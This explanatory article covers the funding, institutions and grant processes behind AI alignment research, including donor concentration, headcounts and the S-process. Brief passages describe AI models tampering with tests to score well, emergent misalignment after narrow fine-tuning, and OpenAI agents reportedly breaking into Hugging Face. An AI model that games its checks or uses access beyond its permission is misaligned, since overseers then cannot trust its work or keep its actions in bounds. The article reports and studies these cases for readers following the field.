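# How AI alignment research depends on its funders, forums and institutions

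## What is alignment research, and what does it need besides ideas?

Alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including those more capable than the people who oversee them, reliably pursue the goals that their developers and users intend. It is narrower than AI safety, which also covers misuse, security and government policy. The field began around 2000 with a handful of people outside universities, and it is still small. A few donors and companies fund much of the research, researchers discuss it on a few websites, and many of them entered the field through a few training programmes.

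The problem comes from how developers build modern AI. They choose examples and a scoring rule rather than writing the model's behaviour line by line, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's billions of numerical weights until its outputs score well. The model may learn the intended goal, or something that merely coincided with it during training. For example, a coding model scored on passing tests can learn to get full marks by writing correct programs or by tampering with the tests. A person who reads the code will catch the crude cases, but that check weakens as the work grows too long or specialised for anyone to read, and as the model meets situations unlike its training. Singh (2026) points out in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that testing can reveal failures but cannot prove that no serious one remains.

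### Experiments and proofs

Empirical alignment work trains, probes or tests actual models. One much-studied finding is called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model, meaning that they trained it further on a small set of examples, in this case computer code with security holes. The model then behaved badly on questions that had nothing to do with code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced the effect with risky financial advice in place of bad code, using Llama-3.3-70B, a model whose weights anyone can download. The rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%. To reduce it, the experimenters extracted a pattern of internal activity linked to honesty from the original model and used it to steer the fine-tuned one. The rate fell to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the variant.

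Theoretical work produces definitions, proofs and conceptual arguments, and needs no experiments on large models. A compact example is the off-switch game, which comes from Stuart Russell's group at the University of California, Berkeley. Suppose a robot has a plan and puts a probability of 0.6 on its being worth 3 to the owner, and 0.4 on its being worth −2. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1.0. Switching itself off yields 0. If the robot waits, and the owner stops the plan only when it is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. In general, for a plan of unknown value *U*,

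E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0),

so a robot that is unsure of its owner's interests, and aims only to serve them, never gains by disabling the switch. The advantage disappears if the robot is certain, and it can reverse if the owner often decides wrongly.

Anyone can check that inequality by hand, but it is much harder to judge whether its assumptions describe any system a company is likely to build. That judgment requires people who know both the mathematics and the systems.

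### From an idea to its readers

An ordinary empirical paper uses much more. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) asked why narrow fine-tuning harms some of a model's answers more than others. They tried different training schedules, but none taught the model the narrow task equally well while making it behave much better elsewhere. They also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Their question came from a published result, so the paper depended on other people's research before they ran any experiments.

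Alignment research also needs money to pay researchers, and their pay varies widely. Anthropic, one of the companies that train the most capable models, advertised alignment research jobs at $350,000 to $500,000 a year, according to *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들*, an October 2026 report in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* puts the average stipend for a computer science doctoral student at roughly a fifth of the median pay of OpenAI's technical staff.

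Paying a researcher also requires a legal employer to run the payroll, sign contracts and take responsibility for how the money is spent. Universities, companies and established charities do this routinely. A new group that isn't a legal entity can use a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers money on its behalf. Readers of the group's papers seldom learn that the sponsor exists.

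The other things research needs are easier to see in a paper's acknowledgements. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the safety features of AI products that act on a user's behalf, had two authors who lived on stipends from MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. MATS also supplied a research manager. Five named people commented on drafts, and participants at two workshops discussed the work. MATS gets much of its money from a small group of donors, so those donors indirectly supported the paper, though it does not name them.

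*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026), a study of how language models work internally, had different backing, and its acknowledgements include none of the private donors who dominate most accounts of the field. A fellowship from the US National Science Foundation supported one author's doctorate, and American intelligence and defence research agencies helped pay for another author's research. Staff at Goodfire, a company that sells tools for studying models, gave feedback, and the company's automated research platform ran several of the exploratory experiments autonomously, with feedback from people.

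Experiments on models require both computing power and access to the models. Llama-3.3-70B has 70 billion weights, which fill 140 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each, before any training starts. That is too much for a desktop computer but manageable for a university cluster or a rented server. Training a frontier model from scratch in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised processors, according to Transformer. Money alone does not determine what a researcher can study. Zhang and colleagues needed to read a model's internal activity, which ordinary paid queries to a commercial chatbot do not reveal. Outsiders who do such work need either a model with public weights or a company's permission.

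Finally, the paper needs somewhere to appear and people able to judge it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites work on this one topic from a leading machine-learning conference, a specialised workshop, and preprint servers, which host papers before formal review. Some researchers post first on web forums. A useful critic must know the earlier experiments well enough to ask, for example, whether the effect would still appear with different test questions. A paper without such readers is still available, but it does little to correct or redirect anyone's work.

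### How the institutions arose

Hardly any of this support existed in 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, had popularised the thought experiment of a machine that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else. In 2005 he founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which gave the study of such risks academic standing until it closed in 2024. LessWrong, a discussion site that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays, opened in 2009. It let readers in several countries argue with one another daily, and some of them later became professional researchers.

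Universities mostly stayed out of alignment research. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that academics had long regarded alignment as "very fringe". Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, gave the subject a base inside a leading computer science department when he founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in 2016.

Large-scale philanthropy arrived at about the same time. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that chiefly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, entered the field in the middle of the 2010s and became its largest donor. In November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving. (It is also the main funder of Transformer, whose article criticises the closeness of the field's donors and researchers.)

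Meanwhile, companies had begun to hire researchers. In the early 2010s DeepMind, now part of Google, offered them more resources and dedicated time than a university could. OpenAI followed in 2015, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Alignment researchers at these companies worked close to the most capable models, but also within businesses that had products to sell.

Alignment research had a charity and a website before it had academic departments, so the field built its own channels for training people, paying them and publishing their work at a time when ordinary science provided none.

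### How many people do the work

The best available estimate for the whole field, from September 2025, is about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and about 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy (McAleese, 2025, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*). Two people working half-time make one full-time equivalent. McAleese searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, visited their websites, and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. His earlier estimate for 2022 was 300 technical and 100 non-technical. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, also gave a total of about 400.

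The published table lists 620 active technical staff, but it includes Apart Research, a group that runs research events, twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. Removing the duplicate brings the total to between 580 and 610. "Technical" also covers security and defences against misuse, so the number who work on alignment itself must be smaller. The active organisations that McAleese classes as theoretical research or as agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, employ 12 people in total. Some theorists are counted in other categories, but most of the field clearly does experimental work.

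A commenter who works on technical safety in a university raised a more serious objection. McAleese had counted people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, but many academics do safety research without using that label. McAleese agreed. Publication figures support the commenter. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified papers at major AI conferences and found that accepted safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers. The 2025 total, from a limited set of conferences, amounts to two papers for every person in McAleese's technical count. Prolific authors and a broad definition of safety may explain some of the gap, but people outside his list probably wrote a large part of this work.

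The only count for 2026 covers company staff. Olson (2026) reported it in a March column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. The companies had declined to give her numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 full-time safety staff among the more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The first three companies said the figure was too low, and xAI did not reply.

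| | McAleese, September 2025 | Glass.ai, March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who counts | Technical AI safety staff | Anyone in safety-related work, including security and users' mental health |
| Anthropic | 40 | 119 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | no separate figure in the column |
| OpenAI | 15 | no separate figure in the column |
| Scope | About 600 people at 68 active organisations | 373 people at four companies |

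Different definitions probably explain most of the threefold gap at Anthropic, and hiring some of it. Adding the two totals would count many people twice. For the field as a whole, a defensible estimate is about 600 technical staff at recognised organisations in late 2025, though this doesn't include everyone in the world who does alignment research. The present figure is very likely higher. McAleese fitted growth of 21% a year, but that rate is unreliable because he assumed that every organisation had its current staff from the year it opened.

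### What dependence means

A field depends on an institution to the extent that losing the institution would do damage that nothing else would soon repair. The loss can affect the amount of research, its direction or its reception. If a donor withdraws and a researcher leaves for a job in banking, the amount falls. If she instead joins an AI company and writes as many papers on topics closer to its products, the amount stays the same but the direction changes. If the forum where her critics gathered shuts down, she may write the same papers but have hardly any readers.

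A donor's share of the budget doesn't directly measure any of this. Suppose a field has $10 million a year and produces 100 papers with it, and a donor who provides $6 million of that money leaves. Of the $6 million, $3 million went to university groups, which can find other grants fairly quickly. Another $2 million went to an independent institute with no other backer. The last $1 million ran a shared computing cluster whose staff write no papers, but 15 papers funded by other donors could not have been produced without it.

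| What the donor paid for | Yearly cost | Papers that need it | Lost in year one | Lost in year three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University groups | $3 million | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Independent institute | $2 million | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Computing cluster | $1 million | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| Total | $6 million | 65 | 45 | 15 |

The donor's budget share was 60%. The field loses 45% of its papers in the first year and 15% in the third, as replacements arrive. Had nobody replaced anything, the loss would have been 65%, more than the budget share, because the cheapest item supported work that other people financed. If *qᵢ* is the number of papers that need item *i*, and *rᵢ(t)* is the fraction of them that a substitute has rescued by time *t*, the loss is

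*L(t)* = Σ *qᵢ* (1 − *rᵢ(t)*),

provided that no paper needs two of the items at once. A donor's accounts show what each item cost. They do not give *q* or *r*, and most disagreements about dependence are really disagreements about *r*.

The donor who replaces the university groups' lost funding had other plans for that money. If those plans were also alignment research, that research loses the funding instead. The field gains when the money would otherwise have been spent outside alignment research.

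*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) tested the effect of removing authors and papers from part of this literature. It mapped 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that a small number of authors and papers account for most of the links between research on AI safety and research on AI ethics. Removing even a few of them from the map pushed the two groups much further apart. But a map of past papers holds everything else fixed, so no other author steps in to make the missing connection, and *r* is in effect zero. The exercise therefore shows where a loss would occur first, but not how long it would last.

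## Who pays for alignment research, and how concentrated is the money?

Private donors, governments and the AI companies themselves pay for alignment research. Coefficient Giving is by far the largest donor. It supplied about 72% of the philanthropic money in the fullest public tally for 2025, and it may supply a little over half in 2026. That tally covers all of AI safety, not just alignment, and leaves out what the companies spend on their own researchers, for which no reliable figure exists.

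### Coefficient Giving

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, Coefficient's main donors, give through the foundation Good Ventures. It has no staff, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, so the couple work through Coefficient. Coefficient now seeks other donors too. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes Coefficient as saying it has raised more than $300 million from other donors in recent years, but that money was for global health and wellbeing.

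Coefficient Giving's spending on AI has grown quickly. According to its September 2026 post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building (courses, fellowships, offices and events that enlarge or improve a research field). It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

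Coefficient gives two main reasons for the hurry. Its staff think very powerful AI may arrive within a few years, and they expect many new donors soon. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so those that expand now will be able to use the new donors' money when it comes.

Individual grants have grown as well. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant ever is $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation where Geoffrey Irving will lead rigorous, large-scale alignment research. That is nearly half of what Coefficient committed to all of AI safety in 2025. Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory that studies how to keep untrustworthy models under control, will receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which measures AI progress and does little or no alignment research, will receive $68 million over three years.

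As those terms suggest, a commitment isn't the same as a year's spending. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) confirms that Coefficient had already promised $1 billion for that year to the recommendations of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Coefficient had also committed more than $150 million to biosecurity, and it funds work on farm animals. That leaves less than $1 billion for AI, so the AI figure probably includes payments due in 2027 or later.

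Outsiders who add up Coefficient's grants get a different number for 2025. The fullest tally is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, an online platform where donors fund projects in public. It credits Coefficient with $409 million because it counts all of the Navigating Transformative AI Fund ($324.3 million) and the GCR Opportunities Fund ($85.0 million). GCR stands for global catastrophic risks, so the total probably includes some grants that have little to do with AI.

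On the other hand, Coefficient's public database omits some very large AI grants, including its grant to Resolution. By autumn 2026, it listed $286.9 million from the two funds for that year, less than Coefficient says it committed in August alone. The figures Coefficient states are a better guide to its work on AI safety, though outsiders can't check them grant by grant.

### Other donors and the OpenAI Foundation

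Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has been the other long-standing large donor. He gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which runs grant rounds for wealthy individuals. He was its sole funder until 2026, when Moskovitz joined him and covered $29.03 million of the $63.13 million recommended in the main round.

Several organisations mostly distribute other people's money. Longview Philanthropy designs giving plans for rich clients, recommends grants for them to make, and runs some funds of its own. The Astralis Foundation pools gifts from more than a dozen donors, none of whom dominates, and spends them largely on AI safety in Europe and Asia. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at BlackRock, runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which combines several donors' money for urgent projects.

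Schmidt Sciences funds mainly academic research, using part of the fortune of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. A newer fund in Berlin relies on Jan Beckers, a German technology investor who pledged in September 2026 to give €50 million over three to seven years.

The OpenAI Foundation could soon outgrow every funder in this group. It is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, so how much it can give depends on the company's value. In June 2026 it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. This programme covers model safety, biological and cyber defences, and the effects of AI on young people, and the foundation hasn't said how much will go to each. According to Manifund, by 1 November it had not published a list of recipients or opened any way for alignment researchers to apply.

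### Governments and the Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, runs the Alignment Project, one of the largest funds devoted to alignment alone. It opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that new partners then brought the total to £27 million (about $36 million). Coefficient's single grant to Resolution is more than four times that total.

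UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* names these partners alongside the institute itself:

| Type | Partners |
| --- | --- |
| Public and research bodies | UK Research and Innovation; the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA); the Canadian AI Safety Institute; the Canadian research organisation CIFAR; Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services |
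| Private funders | Schmidt Sciences, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy |

The partners have not published a full breakdown of who gave what, though OpenAI is the main exception. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* puts its grant at $7.5 million (£5.6 million), about a fifth of the fund and nearly half of the £12 million that arrived after the launch. CIFAR committed $1 million and supports four Canadian projects, each of which receives $165,000 for a year and may get a second year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). One, led by Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta, will use statistics to estimate failure rates too low for ordinary testing to turn up a failure.

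UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, roughly one in thirteen applications. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. Some recipients also get cloud computing and regular advice from UK AISI researchers.

UK AISI's *How to apply* sets out the selection procedure. Staff first checked that applicants were eligible and passed due diligence. They then judged a short expression of interest on five criteria:

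- relevance to the project's research priorities;
- feasibility within the time and budget;
- originality;
- usefulness to people who build, deploy or regulate AI;
- the team's ability to deliver with the resources it asked for.

Shortlisted applicants spent four weeks improving their proposals with a "research sponsor" assigned by the institute. The sponsors did not sit on the panel that made the final assessment. Successful teams receive their money monthly in arrears, after reporting on agreed milestones. Waiting for payment is much easier for a university than for a researcher with no savings, though UK AISI allows advances in exceptional cases.

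The same guidance lets each funder score applications by its own criteria, which a company could in principle use to favour research that suits its products. OpenAI says that its money had no influence on the selection and only paid for more of the projects that reviewers had already approved. This is plausible because OpenAI joined after the launch, but its assurance doesn't cover the other three companies' grants.

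The awards support research that looks little like product development, including work on incentives for AI systems by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying a training method whose results may be easier to predict. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

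It is unclear how long this funding will last. UK AISI announced that applications for another round would open in the summer, but now says on its website that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely. UK AISI's *Grants* lists smaller schemes, including a Challenge Fund that offers up to £200,000 per project. These schemes cover misuse and infrastructure security more than alignment.

In the United States the closest equivalent is AI Forge, which the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run jointly, working with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It supports university-led research on interpretability (how models work internally), control, robustness and assurance. According to Manifund, awards in the second cycle are about $1.5 million over one year, and US universities had until 6 November 2026 to submit abstracts. Each award would exceed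 the Alignment Project's largest grant. Manifund doesn't say how many there will be, but two dozen would match the British fund.

### What the companies spend on their own teams

Frontier AI companies pay their alignment researchers with money from customers and investors. No reliable figure exists for the total. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company keeps its safety and interpretability research in-house because the work has commercial as well as public value. This overlap may be one reason the total is hard to establish. An engineer who gets a model to follow instructions more faithfully is both doing alignment research and improving a product, so an accountant could reasonably count her salary as spending on either.

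Headcounts give a crude estimate of what companies spend on alignment research. Glass.ai counted 373 safety staff at four companies, and multiplying that number by the pay Anthropic advertised for alignment jobs gives $131 million to $187 million. The companies dispute the count, which includes people outside alignment, and the estimate leaves out computing, which may well cost more than the salaries. The only conclusion that merits much confidence is that the companies' spending is too large to ignore.

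Their gifts to outside researchers are much smaller. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up a fund of just over $10 million in 2023 and had distributed most of it by the end of 2025. Google DeepMind joined Schmidt Sciences and others in a 2026 funding call offering a total of up to $10 million for research on the safety of interacting AI systems. Nvidia, which makes the processors that most developers use, has promised British researchers computing time that it values at $250 million over five years.

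### How concentrated is the money?

Manifund listed thirteen funders in its table of 1 November 2026. The amounts below are in millions of dollars, and many are estimates.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
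| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund (Jan Beckers) | no figure | 10 |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly Long-Term Future Fund) | 1.2 | 4 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

Coefficient's share is 409/566, or 72%, for 2025 and 1,000/1,852, or 54%, for 2026. Economists have a standard way to describe the whole distribution. If *sᵢ* is each funder's share of the total, then

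*N* = 1 / Σ *sᵢ*²

is the number of equally large funders that would produce the same concentration. *N* comes to about 1.8 for 2025 and 3.0 for 2026. In other words, thirteen names amount to about three.

The improvement between the two years may not be real, because the table compares outcomes with plans. Manifund's $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is an estimate, and the $200 million for Longview comes from recruitment material that Longview has since taken down. If the foundation gives nothing by the end of the year and Longview only repeats its $60 million, Coefficient's share is 1,000/1,462, or 68%, close to where it was. The disagreement over Coefficient's own total for 2025 matters much less, because using $351 million instead of $409 million lowers its share for that year only to 69%.

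Some money is also counted twice, because Coefficient funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes its own grants, and Zhang's fund passes some of its money through Manifund. Manifund doesn't expect such overlaps to change the overall picture much.

Some rows also share donors. Moskovitz supplied nearly half of SFF's 2026 main round and is among the funders of Lightcone Commons, a new scheme with a similar procedure. Including the $29 million he gave through SFF and the roughly $5 million he tentatively offered Lightcone raises the combined share of Coefficient and Moskovitz from 54% to 56%. Tallinn also funds both schemes, so applicants to both are partly asking the same two people for money.

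A larger problem is that the table covers AI safety in general, and several of Coefficient's peers have priorities other than alignment research. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, concentrates on misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them, while Tallinn wants to restrict AI development through measures such as liability laws and speed limits. Coefficient's share of philanthropic money for alignment research alone could therefore be higher than 72%, though nobody has categorized the grants in enough detail to tell.

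Adding the crude guess at company payrolls to the 2025 total would lower Coefficient's share to between 54% and 59%, and a realistic allowance for the companies' computing would lower it further. But a company's payroll supports its own employees, and researchers at universities or independent institutes can't apply for it.

### Where donors' wealth comes from

Forbes India's *Change agents* put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion, with roughly another $10 billion already in Good Ventures. Meta, Facebook's parent company, now develops large AI models, so if the couple still hold Meta shares, their budget already rises and falls to some extent with the AI market.

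They also have direct ties to the frontier companies. In 2017 their foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit, which gave them no stake in the business. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. His stake was worth an estimated $500 million by November 2025, and it is probably worth far more now, because Anthropic was valued at $380 billion in February 2026 and $1.5 trillion when it listed on the stock market that November.

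A large donor to alignment research who owns part of an AI company has a conflict of interest. Some of that research could embarrass the company or support rules that cost it money, and a grantmaker might avoid such projects without intending to. The couple moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025. Tuna told Forbes India that this would let them put any large return back into philanthropy and remove the appearance of a conflict. The move means they no longer profit personally, but their philanthropy still has a financial interest in Anthropic, because a rise in the company's value gives them more to donate.

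Coefficient went further in October 2026. It sometimes invests in companies that do AI safety or biosecurity work, and by default it will now immediately donate the shares it receives to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets, according to the foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures will then gain if Coefficient's policy grants help a company it has funded. Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. Donating the shares is a cleaner solution than the one for the Anthropic stake, because the proceeds go to a charity with no part in AI policy. However, the announcement concerns future investments and doesn't indicate that the older stake will be treated the same way.

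Anthropic's founders and staff may soon give away far more than any of these sums. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. One per cent of that would exceed what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. The company also matches employees' gifts of shares with its own shares, and about half of staff take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*.

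In October Anthropic promised a further 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund that it will wholly own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* reports that the combined commitments total roughly 20% of the company.

None of this money is committed to alignment yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, the pledges don't commit donors to a particular cause, and Anthropic's example of what its fund might support is help for workers displaced by AI. Donors who follow GiveWell's advice would fund malaria medicine and bed nets.

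Comparable news about OpenAI's staff is scarce. In a widely read projection, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates the new philanthropic wealth from AI at about $370 billion. Her estimate includes only the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made most of his fortune by investing in other start-ups. His best-known charitable project is a study of cash payments to poorer Americans, according to Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026).

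If the Anthropic money does reach alignment research, it will make the conflict of interest much harder to avoid. For example, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in researchers from Redwood and METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, to investigate. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that Redwood depends on philanthropy, and that the next wave of philanthropy will come from shares in the companies that such groups examine. Money for scrutiny would then shrink when AI shares fell, which is when TNW thinks it would be needed most. Whether it would be depends on why they fell. If customers lost interest, the companies would probably build fewer powerful systems too. A crash after a serious accident would be worse, because independent investigators would have more to do while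 donors had less to give.

Critics think that ties to Anthropic already affect grants. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, said publicly that Coefficient had refused to fund her organisation in order to serve Anthropic's interests. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient's predecessor, works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of its founders. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". These ties don't prove Elmore's claim, because a funder can have many reasons for rejecting an advocacy group. Proving it would take evidence about how Coefficient made the decision.

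Transformer found that recipients have different policies on taking money from AI companies and their staff. METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Astralis, itself a funder, refuses gifts from major AI companies and their employees. Epoch accepts money from AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI, all of which could expect offers from newly rich Anthropic staff, had published no policy on such donations.

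## How do funders decide which projects to support?

Funders of alignment research choose projects in four main ways. A foundation's own staff can investigate a proposal and decide. In the S-process, outside evaluators state the value of each additional dollar to a project, and software turns their answers into grant amounts. In regranting, a funder gives chosen individuals a budget to grant at their own discretion. Some funds also make small, rapid grants based on a short application.

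| Method | Time to a decision | Who decides | Typical mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investigation by staff | 12 days in one case at Coefficient Giving | The lead investigator and one colleague | Colleagues with similar views overlook the same good ideas |
| S-process | About five months in 2026 | Evaluators, within budgets that donors set | Evaluators misjudge projects they had little time to study |
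| Regranting | Days or weeks | One person | The regrantor favours people he already knows, or backs a harmful project that others would reject |
| Small rapid grants | Days or weeks, if staff keep up | One or a few fund managers | A short application hides weaknesses, or a backlog leaves applicants without an answer |

The number of evaluators who must approve a grant affects which mistakes a funder makes. Suppose three evaluators look at a good but unusual project, and each independently has a 70% chance of seeing its merit. If all three must agree, the chance of a grant is 0.7³, or 34%. If any one of them can fund it alone, the chance is 1 − 0.3³, or 97%.

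The same freedom makes harmful grants more likely. If ten people can each act alone, and each has a 5% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that somebody funds it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. These figures assume that people judge independently. Evaluators who read the same application and talk to one another will agree more often, so the real differences are smaller.

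### Investigation by a foundation's staff

At Coefficient Giving, one staff member leads the work of investigating a possible grant. In 2026 it simplified its approvals so that only one other person has to sign off. It says it approved a $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. Coefficient probably chose a fast case to report, so an ordinary applicant will likely wait longer.

An extra sign-off catches some bad grants but delays all the good ones. Removing it makes sense if Coefficient's staff are right to be in a hurry, because a research group that starts six months late can't recover the time. But removing the sign-off also gives the lead investigator more influence. An applicant who fails to convince her can try other funders, though none gives nearly as much.

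Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, has evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in four rounds. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), he worries that newly rich donors will give to safe, easily explained choices and cautious grantmaking organisations. He thinks such organisations make correlated mistakes and overlook strange or small opportunities. He was promoting a rival method that would pay him a fee, but the point about correlated mistakes is sound, because ten grantmakers in one office who share the same assumptions and manager are less useful than ten who judge independently.

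One large advantage of permanent staff is that they have time to follow a research group for years and learn from grants that went wrong. SFF's evaluators, by contrast, are supposed to spend about 30 hours on a whole round.

### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls itself a "virtual fund" because it organises applications and evaluations while the donors keep their money until they make the grants. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who has worked at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, set up SFF with Jaan Tallinn's support and helped to develop the S-process.

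1. Applicants submit proposals. A group of people with small budgets of their own, called speculation grantors, can fund some of them straight away.
2. Evaluators read the proposals. For each project, an evaluator draws a curve that shows how much she thinks the next dollar is worth, given what the project has already received.
3. Donors draw similar curves for the evaluators, to show how much money they would entrust to each.
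4. The software simulates the spending. Evaluators take turns, and on each turn an evaluator gives a little money to whichever project has the highest remaining value on her curves.
5. Evaluators discuss the results and revise their curves.
6. Donors make final adjustments, and SFF publishes the recommendations.

For example, suppose an evaluator has $100,000 and likes two projects. She thinks the first dollar to project X is worth 10 units, and that the value falls in a straight line to 0 at $100,000. Every dollar to project Y is worth 4. After X has received *x* dollars, its next dollar is worth

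10 − *x*/10,000.

She should fund X until another dollar given to X is worth no more than a dollar given to Y. Setting 10 − *x*/10,000 equal to 4 gives *x* = 60,000, so X gets $60,000 and Y gets the other $40,000. By her estimates, this split produces 580,000 units of value, compared with 500,000 if everything went to X and 400,000 if everything went to Y.

Now suppose other people have already given X $30,000. The next dollar to X is worth 7 to her, and the value still falls to 4 when X has $60,000 in total. She therefore gives only $30,000 to X and $70,000 to Y. Two evaluators with the same opinions and $100,000 each would also each give $30,000 to X and $70,000 to Y if they took turns.

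How an evaluator spends her budget depends only on how the values on her own curves compare with each other. If she doubled every number, X would start at 20 and Y would be constant at 8, and she would still stop funding X at $60,000. An evaluator who writes down high numbers therefore can't take money from one who writes down low numbers. One enthusiastic evaluator with a large enough budget can also get a project funded, whereas a committee might reject it because most members thought it was merely acceptable.

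The curves can look more precise than they are. Mowshowitz complains that a single number has to reflect many conflicting considerations, and he doesn't see how to avoid this without making the process even more complicated. For an alignment project, these considerations might include the quality of the researchers, the chance that their idea works, and whether someone else would fund it. Two evaluators can draw the same curve for different reasons, so the written notes and discussions are useful to donors.

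The evaluators are rarely full-time grantmakers. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve people evaluated the 2025 round, including Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and three people who chose to stay anonymous. Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate programme about AI risk, evaluated the main track in 2026. Scott Alexander, a blogger, said in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428* that he would help too.

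### Speculation grants and regranting

Regranting is a way to find projects that a central office would miss. A donor might give a budget to a machine-learning researcher who knows several promising students, and the researcher can fund one of them after a conversation. She can decide quickly because she already knows something about the student, but relying on people she knows also means that a stranger with an equally good idea may never get to speak to her.

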